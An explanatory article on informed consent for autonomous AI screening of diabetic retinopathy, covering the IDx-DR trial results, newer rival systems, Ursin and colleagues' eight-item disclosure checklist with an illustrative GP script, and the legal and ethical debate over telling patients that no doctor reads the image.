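# Frank Ursin on informed consent for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy

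## What does the software do, and why does it raise a question about consent?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that analyses photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor reviewing them. It was the first such system in any field of medicine. In *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues (2021) proposed an eight-item checklist of what patients ought to know before they have this test.

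### The disease and the case for screening

The damage starts when tiny bulges called microaneurysms form in the vessel walls, and blood and fatty fluid leak into the retina. Fluid can also collect in the macula, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision. This is called diabetic macular oedema. Patients may notice nothing for a long time, so their retinas have to be examined even when their sight seems good.

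Specialists grade the disease by severity. People with no retinopathy, or only a mild form, need a check once a year. People with more than mild retinopathy, or with macular oedema, need a specialist to examine them and consider treatment. IDx-DR sorts patients into these two groups. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, take the threshold between them from the guidance of the American Academy of Ophthalmology.

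England shows the benefit of regular screening. Its national programme began in 2003 and by 2017–18 was photographing the eyes of 2.2 million people a year, with trained human graders reading the images. Retinopathy had been the leading cause of certified blindness among English people of working age for at least fifty years, but by 2009–10, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, it no longer was. The United States has no such programme. Estimates vary of how many American patients keep up with the yearly examination, but Abràmoff and colleagues put the share below half. One reason is that family doctors may not feel able to judge a retina themselves, so patients need a separate appointment with an eye specialist. Software that reads the photograph during an ordinary diabetes visit spares most patients that appointment.

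### An examination with IDx-DR

The FDA authorised the system for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) lists patients who should not have the test: those who are pregnant, those with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of sight, and those who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. Clinic staff therefore have to ask patients a few questions before photographing their eyes.

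That person is often not a doctor. In *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023), Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, all employees of the manufacturer, followed the system for a year at four American health centres. Staff identified suitable patients from the day's appointments or telephoned them in advance. A medical assistant or nurse then took the photographs just before or after the patient saw the clinician.

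Under the 2018 trial's protocol, the operator takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The software checks within seconds whether the four images are good enough, and if they are not, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator puts in drops to widen the pupils and has up to three more tries. The analysis takes seconds and requires an internet connection to the company's servers.

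Once the images pass, the software gives one of two results. ACP gives the wording of the positive result as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional". The negative result reports nothing beyond mild disease and advises a repeat test in a year. It rules out less than a patient might suppose. Someone with mild retinopathy also receives it, and someone with a different eye disease may too, because the system tests only for more than mild diabetic retinopathy. In the trial, it did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. Depending on the clinic, either the operator or the clinician tells the patient the result. At all four centres that Goldstein and colleagues followed, staff booked the specialist appointment before a patient with a positive result went home.

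The software uses separate detectors to check the focus, colour balance, exposure and field of view of each picture. Other detectors search for the lesions that eye doctors look for: microaneurysms, haemorrhages and the fatty deposits called exudates. Most of these lesion detectors are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise visual patterns from examples. The developers trained each one separately, using more than a million small patches of retinal images in all. Another machine-learning algorithm, also trained separately, combines the detectors' outputs into a single result. An alternative would be to train one large network to produce the result directly from the photograph. The choice between these designs affects how much a doctor can explain to a patient.

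### Who makes the diagnosis

IDx-DR is an autonomous AI, which means that the clinic uses its output as the diagnostic result and no clinician reviews the images. In the more familiar arrangement, decision support, a program advises a clinician who still makes the judgement. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, classify most software for age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease, as decision support. Writers don't always keep the terms apart. Ursin and colleagues describe what IDx-DR provides as "algorithmic decision support without the oversight of a physician", which is autonomous AI as defined here.

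There is also some disagreement about whether the output is a diagnosis. Ursin and colleagues write that the system's recommendation "actually is a diagnosis". Hanhart and colleagues regard it as screening, which picks out the people a specialist should see and leaves the final diagnosis to the specialist. Both descriptions seem right, for different patients. A patient with a positive result goes on to a human examiner, who can correct a false alarm. If the result is negative, nobody looks at the patient's retina for a year unless symptoms appear, so the software's answer is the only diagnosis the patient gets. Hanhart and colleagues estimate that patients with negative results may make up 85–90% of a screened population.

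In the British evaluations that Retinal Physician describes, software made a first pass through the images, and human graders then examined every case it flagged and a sample of the cases it cleared. This was more cautious than the American system, which has no built-in human review. The American system's manufacturer accepts liability for misdiagnosis, which is consistent with the claim that no doctor makes the judgment.

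### The 2018 trial

The FDA's decision rested in large part on one study. Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites in the United States. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, and an outside research organisation managed the data. Before the trial began, another outside firm locked the software so that it could not keep learning from new images, and barred IDx from accessing it until the data were final. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

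The researchers used gradings from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded retinal images for large clinical trials, as the reference standard. Certified photographers took additional stereo photographs of every participant, covering more than twice the area of retina that the software had to work with, and a cross-sectional scan of the macula. Three expert readers graded the photographs without knowing what the software had reported, and the majority grade was used. The comparison was demanding because the readers could see disease in parts of the retina that the software's images did not show.

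Of the 900 participants, 892 completed every procedure and 819 had results that could be fully analysed. The reading centre found more than mild disease in 198 of the 819, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the 621 others. The software therefore missed 25 people with more than mild disease and would have sent 65 people without it to a specialist. It flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form.

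These results are usually summarized as a sensitivity of 87.2% (the share of people with the disease whom the test flags) and a specificity of 90.7% (the share of people without it whom the test clears). The FDA's announcement used the raw figures, 87.4% and 89.5%. The figures differ because the researchers, partway through, sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, then used a statistical model that corrected the specificity for this. Both headline figures exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below its target. Earlier studies that held ophthalmologists to the same grading standard found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%.

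The software also gave a usable result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 participants whom the reading centre had graded. Nearly a quarter of participants needed the eye drops first.

The 819 participants in this trial were the test group, and the software had finished its training before any of them had their eyes photographed. Ursin and colleagues mistakenly write that the system "was trained on a diverse population of 819 participants", an error worth correcting because a doctor might pass it on to patients.

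### Where such systems stand in 2026

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, renamed IDx-DR to LumineticsCore in March 2023. It has two rivals with FDA clearance. Eyenuk's EyeArt was cleared in 2020 and had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in its pivotal trial. The newest, AEYE-DS, needs only one photograph of each eye and works with a handheld or desktop camera.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports the results of three studies of AEYE-DS. Sensitivity was 92–93% and specificity 89–94%, more than 99% of cases gave a usable result, and about nine patients in ten needed no drops. These figures are better than IDx-DR's, and the paper, most of whose authors work for the manufacturer, presents them as a generational advance. However, the total of 1,210 patients counts 317 people twice,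 because the second study re-photographed a subset of the first with a different camera. Few participants in each study had the disease, so the confidence intervals for sensitivity are wide (83–97% in the largest study) and overlap with that of IDx-DR. The two systems were also tested on different patients, and Retinal Physician warns against ranking products across separate trials for that reason.

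A cheaper camera can also reduce accuracy. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested a version of the LumineticsCore software on a handheld device that captures a smaller area of the retina. Its sensitivity was 81.5% and its specificity 82.2%. They argue that the loss is acceptable because a test that many more clinics can afford will find more disease overall.

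It is harder to say how many patients these systems examine. According to Hanhart and colleagues, the manufacturer of LumineticsCore reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, but a clinic may seldom use it. After a year, the four health centres in the study by Goldstein and colleagues were together performing 174 examinations a month. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports a broader count by Shah and colleagues, from the records of 62 American healthcare organisations. They found that 3,440 of nearly five million patients with diabetes, fewer than one in a thousand, had had an AI examination since a billing code for it came into force in 2021. The rate barely changed between 2021 and 2023.

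Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports a talk by Grayson Armstrong of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital network that installed AI cameras in 20 clinics over three years. The clinics have carried out just over 4,000 examinations, of which 18% were positive. Only 72% produced a usable result, compared with 96.1% in the 2018 trial.

### The question of consent

Photographing the retina is a minor procedure, whether a physician or software reads the image. Normally a physician is responsible for the diagnosis, but here the software makes it without one. A patient photographed in a doctor's office could reasonably assume that a doctor will look at the picture.

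Clinics handle that assumption differently. The network in Boston gave out leaflets and put up posters to tell patients about the AI. Goldstein and colleagues set out a workflow that runs from picking the patient to booking the referral. It includes sessions to explain the algorithm to clinicians, but no step for consent.

Informed consent is a competent patient's voluntary authorisation of a procedure, given with adequate information and understanding. Ursin and colleagues divide it into five elements, which they take from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King:

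- Disclosure: the clinician gives the patient the information needed for an autonomous decision.
- Understanding: the patient is able to take that information in. An accurate account of neural networks that goes over the patient's head would not be enough.
- Voluntariness: the patient is free to refuse, which in practice requires some alternative, such as an appointment with an eye specialist.
- Competence: the patient has the capacity to make decisions of this kind.
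- Decision: the patient actually agrees or declines.

Ursin and colleagues add eight new items to disclosure, understanding and voluntariness. They set aside the patient's competence and decision because these work the same way whether a person or a program reads the image.

Frank Ursin, Cristian Timmermann, Marcin Orzechowski and Florian Steger worked at the Institute of the History, Philosophy and Ethics of Medicine at Ulm University in Germany when their paper appeared in *Frontiers in Medicine* in July 2021. By then, legal scholars in the United States and Europe had begun to discuss what the law requires doctors to tell patients about medical AI. But a doctor can satisfy the law and still not tell a patient something that matters to them. The Ulm group found no publication that specified what doctors ethically should tell patients about this particular examination, although clinics had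 been able to buy IDx-DR for three years. They used IDx-DR as their example and meant their answer to apply to EyeArt and other commercial systems as well.

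## What does the checklist tell doctors to disclose, and how was it made?

Ursin and colleagues built their checklist from what other authors had proposed telling patients about diagnostic AI. In January 2021 they searched two databases of research papers, PubMed and Web of Science, for these proposals and then sorted them into eight items.

### The two literature searches

Ursin and colleagues began by searching for papers that mentioned diabetic retinopathy, some term for AI, and either "consent" or "information". This narrow search returned 537 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 401 titles and abstracts and assessed the full text of 53 papers. Only four described how researchers had obtained consent for an AI diagnosis, and none of these specified what a doctor should tell the patient. All 53 papers reported research on the technology, so their authors had no particular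 reason to discuss consent in ordinary care.

For the broad search, Ursin and his colleagues left diabetic retinopathy out of the search terms and looked for any paper that combined "informed consent" with "artificial intelligence". They found 60 records, screened 43 of them and read 24 in full. They excluded 13 papers on other subjects, such as decisions in surgery, psychotherapy apps and self-driving cars, and kept 11.

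They took from each paper the information its authors wanted patients to have and the ethical reason for providing it. They counted an item as new only if it followed from the use of AI and not from the examination itself. A warning that eye drops can temporarily blur a patient's vision, for instance, would not qualify, because the drops have that effect whether a person or an AI reads the photograph.

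### The eight items

In the table, a "black box" is a system where people can see the inputs and outputs but not the reasons for a particular output. "Algorithmic bias" there means that a program works less well for some groups of patients, often because the data it learned from included few people like them. The last column gives the number of papers that Ursin and colleagues cite for each item.

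| What the patient should learn | Element of consent | Justification in the paper | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A program makes the diagnosis without a physician's oversight | Disclosure | Openness about technology respects patients' autonomy, values and preferences | 2 |
| 2. What data go into the program and what comes out | Understanding | Most such programs are black boxes, so patients need at least this much to understand the procedure | 3 |
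| 3. How the program learned from examples and how it generates its output | Understanding | Patients have a right to know how a program reaches a medical decision if no physician meaningfully intervenes | 3 |
| 4. The risk of cyber-attack | Disclosure | Patients should know of new risks that arise from the technology and its uncertain predictions | 1 |
| 5. The risk of algorithmic bias | Disclosure | As for item 4 | 1 |
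| 6. The risk of a false positive or false negative result | Disclosure | As for item 4 | 1 |
| 7. The right to a second opinion from a trained physician | Voluntariness | Patients may refuse a procedure, and they also have a positive right to an alternative that a physician performs | 3 |
| 8. Whether and how anyone will use the patient's data beyond the diagnosis | Disclosure | Data ownership, security and privacy require it | 1 |

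Five of the checklist's items concern disclosure, two concern understanding and one concerns voluntariness. None concerns competence or the decision itself, which AI does not change.

Ursin and colleagues sort the items a little loosely. They put items 2 and 3 under understanding, apparently because these help a patient make sense of the rest, but a doctor must also disclose them before anyone can understand them.

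Ursin and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to Item 7: if many patients chose a direct referral to an eye specialist, the clinic would lose the benefit it bought the system for. The item's legal backing also varies by place. Ursin and colleagues read Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to human oversight and a second opinion when a decision is fully automated. They cite no equivalent American rule.

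### Two kinds of explanation

A doctor could disclose all eight items without the patient understanding them, so Ursin and colleagues recommend two kinds of explanation. A why-explanation gives the patient a reason to trust the system. Their example is that the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, so a patient who trusts the agency can trust the device too. A how-explanation describes in simple terms how the system works. The doctor can explain that the program learned to detect patterns of disease in images, and describe some of the easier steps.

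They take the distinction from the computer scientist Wolter Pieters, who wrote about expert systems and electronic voting. In *Explanation and Trust* (2010), Pieters uses "confidence" to mean relying on something without considering the risks or the alternatives, as most people rely on the electricity supply. He uses "trust" to mean relying on something after comparing the options, as when someone chooses a bank. Why-explanations produce confidence without opening the black box, while how-explanations open it far enough for a person to make that comparison.

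Pieters illustrates this with voting machines. Dutch voters had to use whatever method their local authority chose, so the government could get by for years on general assurances. In British pilot schemes, voters could choose between several methods and needed some detail to do so. A patient who may see an eye specialist instead is in the position of the British voters. FDA authorisation is worth mentioning to that patient, but it doesn't help them much in choosing between the software and the specialist.

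Ursin and colleagues write that why-explanations provide transparency and how-explanations provide justification, which reverses the pairing in Pieters, from whom they borrow the distinction. Pieters's version makes more sense, since an agency's approval may justify using a device but doesn't make anything about it transparent.

Doctors can also explain less about how this software reaches a diagnosis than about how they read an ordinary scan. If a patient asks for the reason behind a diagnosis, a radiologist can point to a place on the X-ray, but according to Ursin and colleagues, a physician with a result from IDx-DR can't do that.

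To help patients understand the information, Ursin and his colleagues recommend adding a video, an interactive program or teach-back, in which patients repeat the information in their own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes. They write that all these methods significantly improve on the standard approach, but the review they cite found mixed results. Teach-back and similar methods improved comprehension in all three trials that tested them, and interactive programs did so in 11 of 13, but videos and other audiovisual material did so in only 15 of 27. Most of the trials concerned surgery, and the reviewers excluded consent for screening tests. Teach-back is probably still the best choice for a GP, because it needs no equipment and lets the doctor see immediately whether the patient has understood.

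### What this asks of general practitioners

One of the paper's two conclusions for general practitioners is that they need to understand the technology before they can explain it: how such systems are built, what data they are trained on, and where they fall short. Ursin and colleagues support calls for special training. In a published commentary on the paper, Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021), two of whom hold shares in the manufacturer, report that the company already teaches camera operators, and the physicians who order the test, how to discuss the system with patients. It also supplies an "AI facts label" with the result, covering the algorithm's accuracy and the evidence for it.

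Ursin and colleagues also conclude that doctors should correct both excessive fear and excessive confidence. They suggest describing the risks and benefits, for example with studies that compare the software's accuracy with that of eye doctors. They expect patients who accept the test, knowing its limits, to avoid a long wait for a specialist. This hope is reasonable, but it concerns uptake, and a patient who understands everything and still prefers the specialist has made an equally valid choice.

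### An illustrative script

In this illustrative script, which is not from the paper, a GP covers all eight items for IDx-DR. The numbers in brackets match the table.

> I'd like us to check your eyes for damage from diabetes, because we can treat it best before you notice anything wrong. The nurse will take two photographs of each eye, and a computer program will read them. No doctor will check its answer before you get it (1). If the program finds more than mild damage, we'll book you in with an eye specialist. If it doesn't, we'll repeat the test in a year. It doesn't test for other eye diseases (2). It learned to recognize signs of damage, such as tiny bleeds, from a very large number of small pieces of eye photographs, and it looks for those signs in your pictures (3). It makes mistakes. In the main trial it missed about one in eight of the people who had this level of disease, and it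 wrongly flagged about one in ten of those who didn't (6). Programs like this can work less well for groups of people who were rare in the pictures they learned from. This one worked about equally well across sexes and ethnic groups, though the trial could have missed a small difference (5). Your pictures go over the internet to the company's computers, so there is some risk that a criminal could see or tamper with them (4). The company won't use them for anything except this test (8). If you'd rather have an eye specialist examine you, now or after the result, I'll refer you, but you may have to wait (7). Before you decide, could you tell me in your own words what happens if the program finds nothing?

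The sentence on data use is invented, and each clinic would have to replace it with the terms of its own contract. The rest follows the 2018 trial and the published accounts of the system. The script doesn't include the term "black box" because Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava deny that the program is one.

The checklist takes around two minutes to read aloud, not counting the patient's questions. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) sets out a conversation of 60 to 90 seconds for medical AI in general. The doctor discloses the AI in one sentence, spends half a minute on a plain-language label, offers a link to further detail and finishes with a teach-back question. The opening sentence includes the assurance that "a human remains responsible for your care", which suits decision support but could mislead a patient examined with IDx-DR into thinking that somebody will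 check the result.

### Weaknesses of the method

The searches were a sensible way to find out what ethicists and lawyers had suggested by early 2021, but they are weaker support for the claim that doctors ought to disclose these eight things. The broad search included only papers that mentioned some new content for the consent conversation, so a paper that argued against adding any could not have shortened the list. A citation in the table also does not always mean that the source endorses the item. One of the two sources for item 1 is a legal analysis that, as Ursin and colleagues report, finds that American doctors may have no legal duty to mention AI unless the patient asks. (Ursin and colleagues think silence may amount to deceit.) The broad search also omitted the terms "machine learning", "deep learning" and "algorithm", which the narrow search had included, and may have missed papers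 as a result.

All three risk items rest on a single work of philosophy, Kiener's *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* (2020), but the checklist departs from it. Kiener holds that doctors must disclose these risks "under certain circumstances", depending on how bad and how likely the harm is. Ursin and colleagues drop this condition. They also use Kiener's term "mismatch" for item 6 but change its meaning. For Kiener, a mismatch occurs when a program relies on an assumption that holds for most patients but not for the one being diagnosed. In the checklist, it covers any false positive or false negative.

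In that broader sense, item 6 hardly meets the paper's own standard of novelty. Every diagnostic test produces some false results, and Ursin and colleagues concede that doctors have limited accuracy too. Patients should be told how often IDx-DR is wrong, but a conscientious doctor would also tell them how often a blood test is wrong.

Nobody asked patients or GPs what belonged on the checklist. Later studies did ask patients. Willis, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, surveyed 1,577 people with diabetes about bringing AI into England's eye screening programme. They report that people with diabetes most wanted to know whether the AI works for everyone, how reliable the evidence is, how it has done in other countries, whether private information is safe from sale, and whether there is a second review. Most of these questions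 are covered by the checklist in some form.

The checklist has no item on who is responsible for the AI's errors, although Ursin and colleagues mention liability in their introduction as one of the ethical challenges of such systems. More than 70% of those surveyed were concerned about responsibility for errors, and a similar share about how anyone would check the AI's quality. For IDx-DR, the omission is easy to repair because a doctor could simply tell patients that the manufacturer accepts liability. The survey has limits, since fewer than one in twenty of the people who received a text message responded, and the questions presented AI as an aid to human graders, not as a replacement for them.

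In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) report on online focus groups with 42 American patients, using examples from heart care. Participants asked about training data, accuracy and data sharing, all of which the checklist covers. They also asked about three further things it leaves out: who made the tool, how it compared with standard care and what it would cost them. Cost is an obvious question for American patients, but a search for ethical arguments about AI could easily miss it.

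The checklist also doesn't rank its items, so a GP with one minute to spare can't tell from it whether to leave out cyber-attacks or the absence of a doctor. In an experiment reported in *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI*, Park (2024) asked 1,000 South Koreans to rate how important various information about an AI tool would be to their decision about treatment. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils in an American hospital network, nearly all of them white and most with university degrees. On a five-point scale, agreement that all patients should be informed about AI in their care averaged 4.48, compared with 3.33 for a right to opt out. This would put item 1 well ahead of item 7, at least for this group. A single ranking may not suit everyone,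 since Black and Asian respondents to the English survey worried more about data security than white respondents did.

Ursin and colleagues also don't say how much detail is enough. "Explanation of the AI's training" could mean the one sentence in the script above or a lecture on neural networks. Pieters warns that too much information can defeat consent as surely as too little, because superfluous details invite distrust and people may then refuse for no good reason. A patient in *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* (2026) similarly said that hearing AI was involved would only have made them wonder whether the tube was bigger and the procedure more painful. Other patients in that study would have liked written information beforehand.

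Stein and colleagues propose matching the conversation to the clinical risk and to how much say the patient needs. Their three levels are only informing patients, seeking their assent, and obtaining full consent. Stroud and colleagues would let patients choose how much detail they get, starting with a label of brief facts and offering a longer handout to anyone who wants it.

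## Must the patient be told that a machine is making the diagnosis?

Ursin and colleagues call the first item on the checklist, that a program makes the diagnosis without a physician's oversight, the "most controversial". They acknowledge that ethicists and lawyers are each divided over whether informed consent requires doctors to mention an opaque medical AI. They think not mentioning it is unethical because it "may amount to a form of deceit", but they don't develop this argument.

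### Silence as deceit

Not mentioning the software isn't lying, but it can still deceive a patient if the clinician knows that the patient believes something false, the belief matters to the patient's choice, and the patient relies on the clinician to correct it. Nobody accuses a doctor of deceit for not mentioning that a machine counted the cells in a blood sample, because few patients think the doctor counted them. But patients may well expect a doctor to look at a photograph of their eye.

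The patient in this case falsely believes that a doctor will look at the pictures. Saying "No doctor will look at these pictures" would correct that belief without mentioning AI, while saying "we use AI to help read your pictures" would not. Item 1 combines the doctor's absence and the use of AI, but the argument from deceit supports disclosing the first much more strongly than the second.

Ursin and colleagues cite no evidence on how many patients hold this belief. Some would probably guess that a machine made the diagnosis when a nurse gives them a result almost at once. But a clinic shouldn't rely on patients guessing when it can tell them in one sentence.

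### American consent law

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that an American doctor who stays silent about AI usually does not breach the law of informed consent. About half the states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances, and the rest require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find material to the decision. Doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and no court expects them to list these. Cohen thinks a court applying either standard would probably treat an AI recommendation as another such input. A patient who asked about AI and got a false answer would have a better claim.

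Medical practice gives little reason to expect more from the first standard. According to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026), clinicians rarely tell patients when AI has contributed to a scan finding, although several American health systems have begun to mention it in their imaging consent forms.

Cohen is less sure about software that replaces the doctor. He compares it with cases in which someone other than the agreed surgeon operated, such as *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), where a New Jersey court found a breach of informed consent. He also imagines a patient who goes to a famous diagnostician but gets a junior colleague's diagnosis without being told. Cohen thinks this patient might have a claim too. He thinks the comparison with AI grows stronger the more automatically a clinic adopts the software's output, and with IDx-DR, adoption is fully automatic.

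A lawsuit still wouldn't be easy to win. Consent cases rarely concern diagnosis, and some states limit the doctrine to surgery. A patient at a family doctor's office has usually not chosen a particular expert to read the photograph. Cohen also points out that doctors may prescribe aspirin without explaining, or even knowing, how it works, because they have good reason to believe it works. FDA authorisation gives them a similar reason to rely on IDx-DR.

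The legal position had changed little by October 2025. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics for *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there was little case law and that consent doctrine did not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Cohen and Gerke are describing legal liability, and a doctor who is not liable could still have deceived the patient.

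### The right to refuse

The main ethical challenge comes from Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024). He uses "disclosure thesis" for the claim that clinicians are ethically obliged to tell patients when they use medical machine learning. He quotes the remark about deceit as an example of the accepted view but does not treat deceit as a separate argument. He then rejects four arguments for the thesis, from risk, rights, materiality and autonomy.

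Hatherley asks whether it is morally wrong not to tell patients that AI is being used, so he can accept that telling them is sometimes wise. He also restricts his case to locked systems used for decision support. IDx-DR is locked, but it doesn't support a clinician's judgement because no clinician makes one, so his replies may not apply to it.

The argument from rights draws on a proposal by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Patients can't refuse something they don't know about, so this right would create a duty to tell them. Hatherley distinguishes a strong version of the right, which covers any use of AI, from a weak version, which covers only diagnosis or planning that a machine performs entirely. Ploug and Holm base the strong version on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. For example, a patient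 might refuse AI for fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis.

Hatherley objects that this would let patients refuse far too much. People's rational concerns about managed care, the American arrangement in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment, don't give each patient a right to opt out of it. He adds that as machine learning becomes part of ordinary X-ray and MRI machines, hospitals would have to maintain a second set of equipment for patients who refuse it.

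For IDx-DR, the weak version is enough. Hatherley doesn't argue against it, because decision support always involves a clinician. His point about cost is also weaker here, since the alternative is an eye specialist, to whom the clinic already refers every patient with a positive result. Specialists' time is limited, but a referral requires far less than a duplicate hospital. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026), which concerns language models, similarly argues that clinicians should respect a refusal where this is safe and feasible, but that an institution need not run a complete parallel service without AI.

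The weak version has a basis in a patient's ordinary right to decline a test and choose a reasonable alternative. This is a simpler basis than concerns about the future of society, which would still leave the weak version open to the managed-care objection. A patient who doesn't know about the software can exercise the right to decline, but may not see any reason to.

### Whether the information is material

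The argument from materiality holds that doctors must disclose AI because it matters to patients' decisions. Jessica Findley and colleagues (2020), whose version Hatherley discusses, count information as material if disclosing it would lead a substantial number of patients to decide differently. Hatherley makes four replies:

- AI advice resembles the other inputs on Cohen's list, which doctors need not disclose.
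- Patients' preferences can't establish a duty. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would not have to disclose their sexuality.
- Researchers have found that people distrust algorithms they use themselves, but not that they distrust a doctor who uses one.
- This distrust persists even when the algorithm performs better, so it is irrational, and the law asks what a reasonable patient would want to know.

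The first reply fails for IDx-DR because the software produces the result itself instead of informing someone's judgement. The third also fails, because the patient has to rely on the algorithm directly. Patients seem to care whether AI assists a physician or works alone. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics* (2020), 94% of respondents would endorse an accurate AI system as a physician's assistant, but only 41% would consider one that worked alone at the physician's practice, and 38% would not.

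The second reply still holds, although its example is weaker than it looks. A doctor's sexuality doesn't affect the quality of the examination, but the choice between this software and a specialist affects which diseases the examination can find. This difference also answers part of the fourth reply. A patient who wants an examination that might also detect glaucoma has a good reason to choose the specialist. Without such a reason, it may be irrational to prefer a less accurate human reader, and ophthalmologists did poorly when earlier researchers held them to the standard used in the 2018 trial.

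Hatherley's treatment of materiality has a further weakness. Much of it concerns whether patients would change their decisions, but the legal test Cohen quotes is whether a reasonable person would regard the information as "significant" when deciding. Someone may find a fact significant and still consent.

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California of AI that takes notes during appointments. When clinics notified patients in a standard way, fewer than 0.5% refused the technology. By Findley's measure, the information was hardly material. Yet most Americans say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. The best evidence is a survey of 2,021 US adults from June and July 2023, reported by Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence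 in Health Care*. After watching a video about AI in health care, participants rated how true it was that being told about its use in their own care mattered to them. Of these participants, 62.7% chose "very true", the highest of four options, and only 4.8% chose "not at all true". Older and better-educated people tended to want notice more.

Platt and colleagues conclude that health systems should now ask when and how to notify patients, not whether to. Their data don't fully support this, for the reason Hatherley gives in his second reply. The survey question also mentioned no drawback to being notified, such as a longer appointment, and it covered AI in general, from note-taking to diagnosis. The survey is good evidence that patients would welcome notification, but it doesn't measure how much they mind that no doctor reads the image.

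### Autonomy and blame

According to the argument from autonomy, AI can interfere with the decisions that doctors and patients make together. One reason is that programs have values built into them. One of Hatherley's examples is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that put length of life ahead of quality of life when it ranked cancer treatments. A diagnostic program also needs a threshold for calling a result positive, and a patient who dreads a missed diagnosis might want a lower one than the developers chose. The other reason is that a doctor may be unable to say why the program diagnosed one condition and not another.

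Hatherley answers that a program in an assistive role leaves the doctor free to discuss the options and depart from its advice. This answer doesn't apply to IDx-DR, where nobody is there to adjust the threshold for a worried patient. He also argues that patients aren't told about the values in textbooks or each doctor's personal threshold for making a diagnosis. That comparison does apply to IDx-DR, since a human grader also has to decide when a faint mark counts as disease.

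Hatherley observes that telling patients that an opaque AI is being used wouldn't explain how it reached its answer. A doctor asked for reasons would still have to say that the AI gave the answer. This is also true of IDx-DR, but disclosure there lets a patient who wants reasons choose a specialist who can give them.

Hatherley's last concern is that disclosure could harm patients. If a program is unreliable, the hospital shouldn't use it, or should give it only a small role. Instead, the hospital may disclose the program, obtain consent and claim to have done its duty, and so shift responsibility for the program's failures onto the patients who accepted it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) make the same complaint in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* and draw a more useful conclusion. They argue that a health system must first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only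 then ask which uses to leave to the patient's choice. They contrast a chatbot that screens for depression, which a patient can decline, with an automatic sepsis warning built into the hospital's records, which neither patient nor doctor can usually switch off.

IDx-DR is more like the chatbot. It has been through a trial and FDA review, and a patient can go to a specialist instead. The manufacturer also accepts liability for misdiagnosis, so telling patients about the software need not leave them with the consequences of its mistakes. Hatherley's warning is a good reason not to treat consent as a substitute for evidence, but it doesn't justify failing to tell patients about software that already has that evidence.

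### The framework of Mello, Char and Xu

In July 2025 Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and her colleagues Char and Xu published a framework in the medical journal *JAMA* for deciding which AI tools to disclose. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) gives the survey figures they cite. Six in ten US adults were uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. 63% said it was "very true" that they wanted to be notified, which matches the result Platt and colleagues report.

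Mello and her colleagues argue, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, that telling patients about every AI tool would overwhelm them and could erode their trust. They say the decision to disclose should depend on the tool's risk of physical harm and on how far the patient can act on the information. Even when a tool doesn't need individual disclosure, health organisations should be open about their use of AI in general and involve patients in overseeing it.

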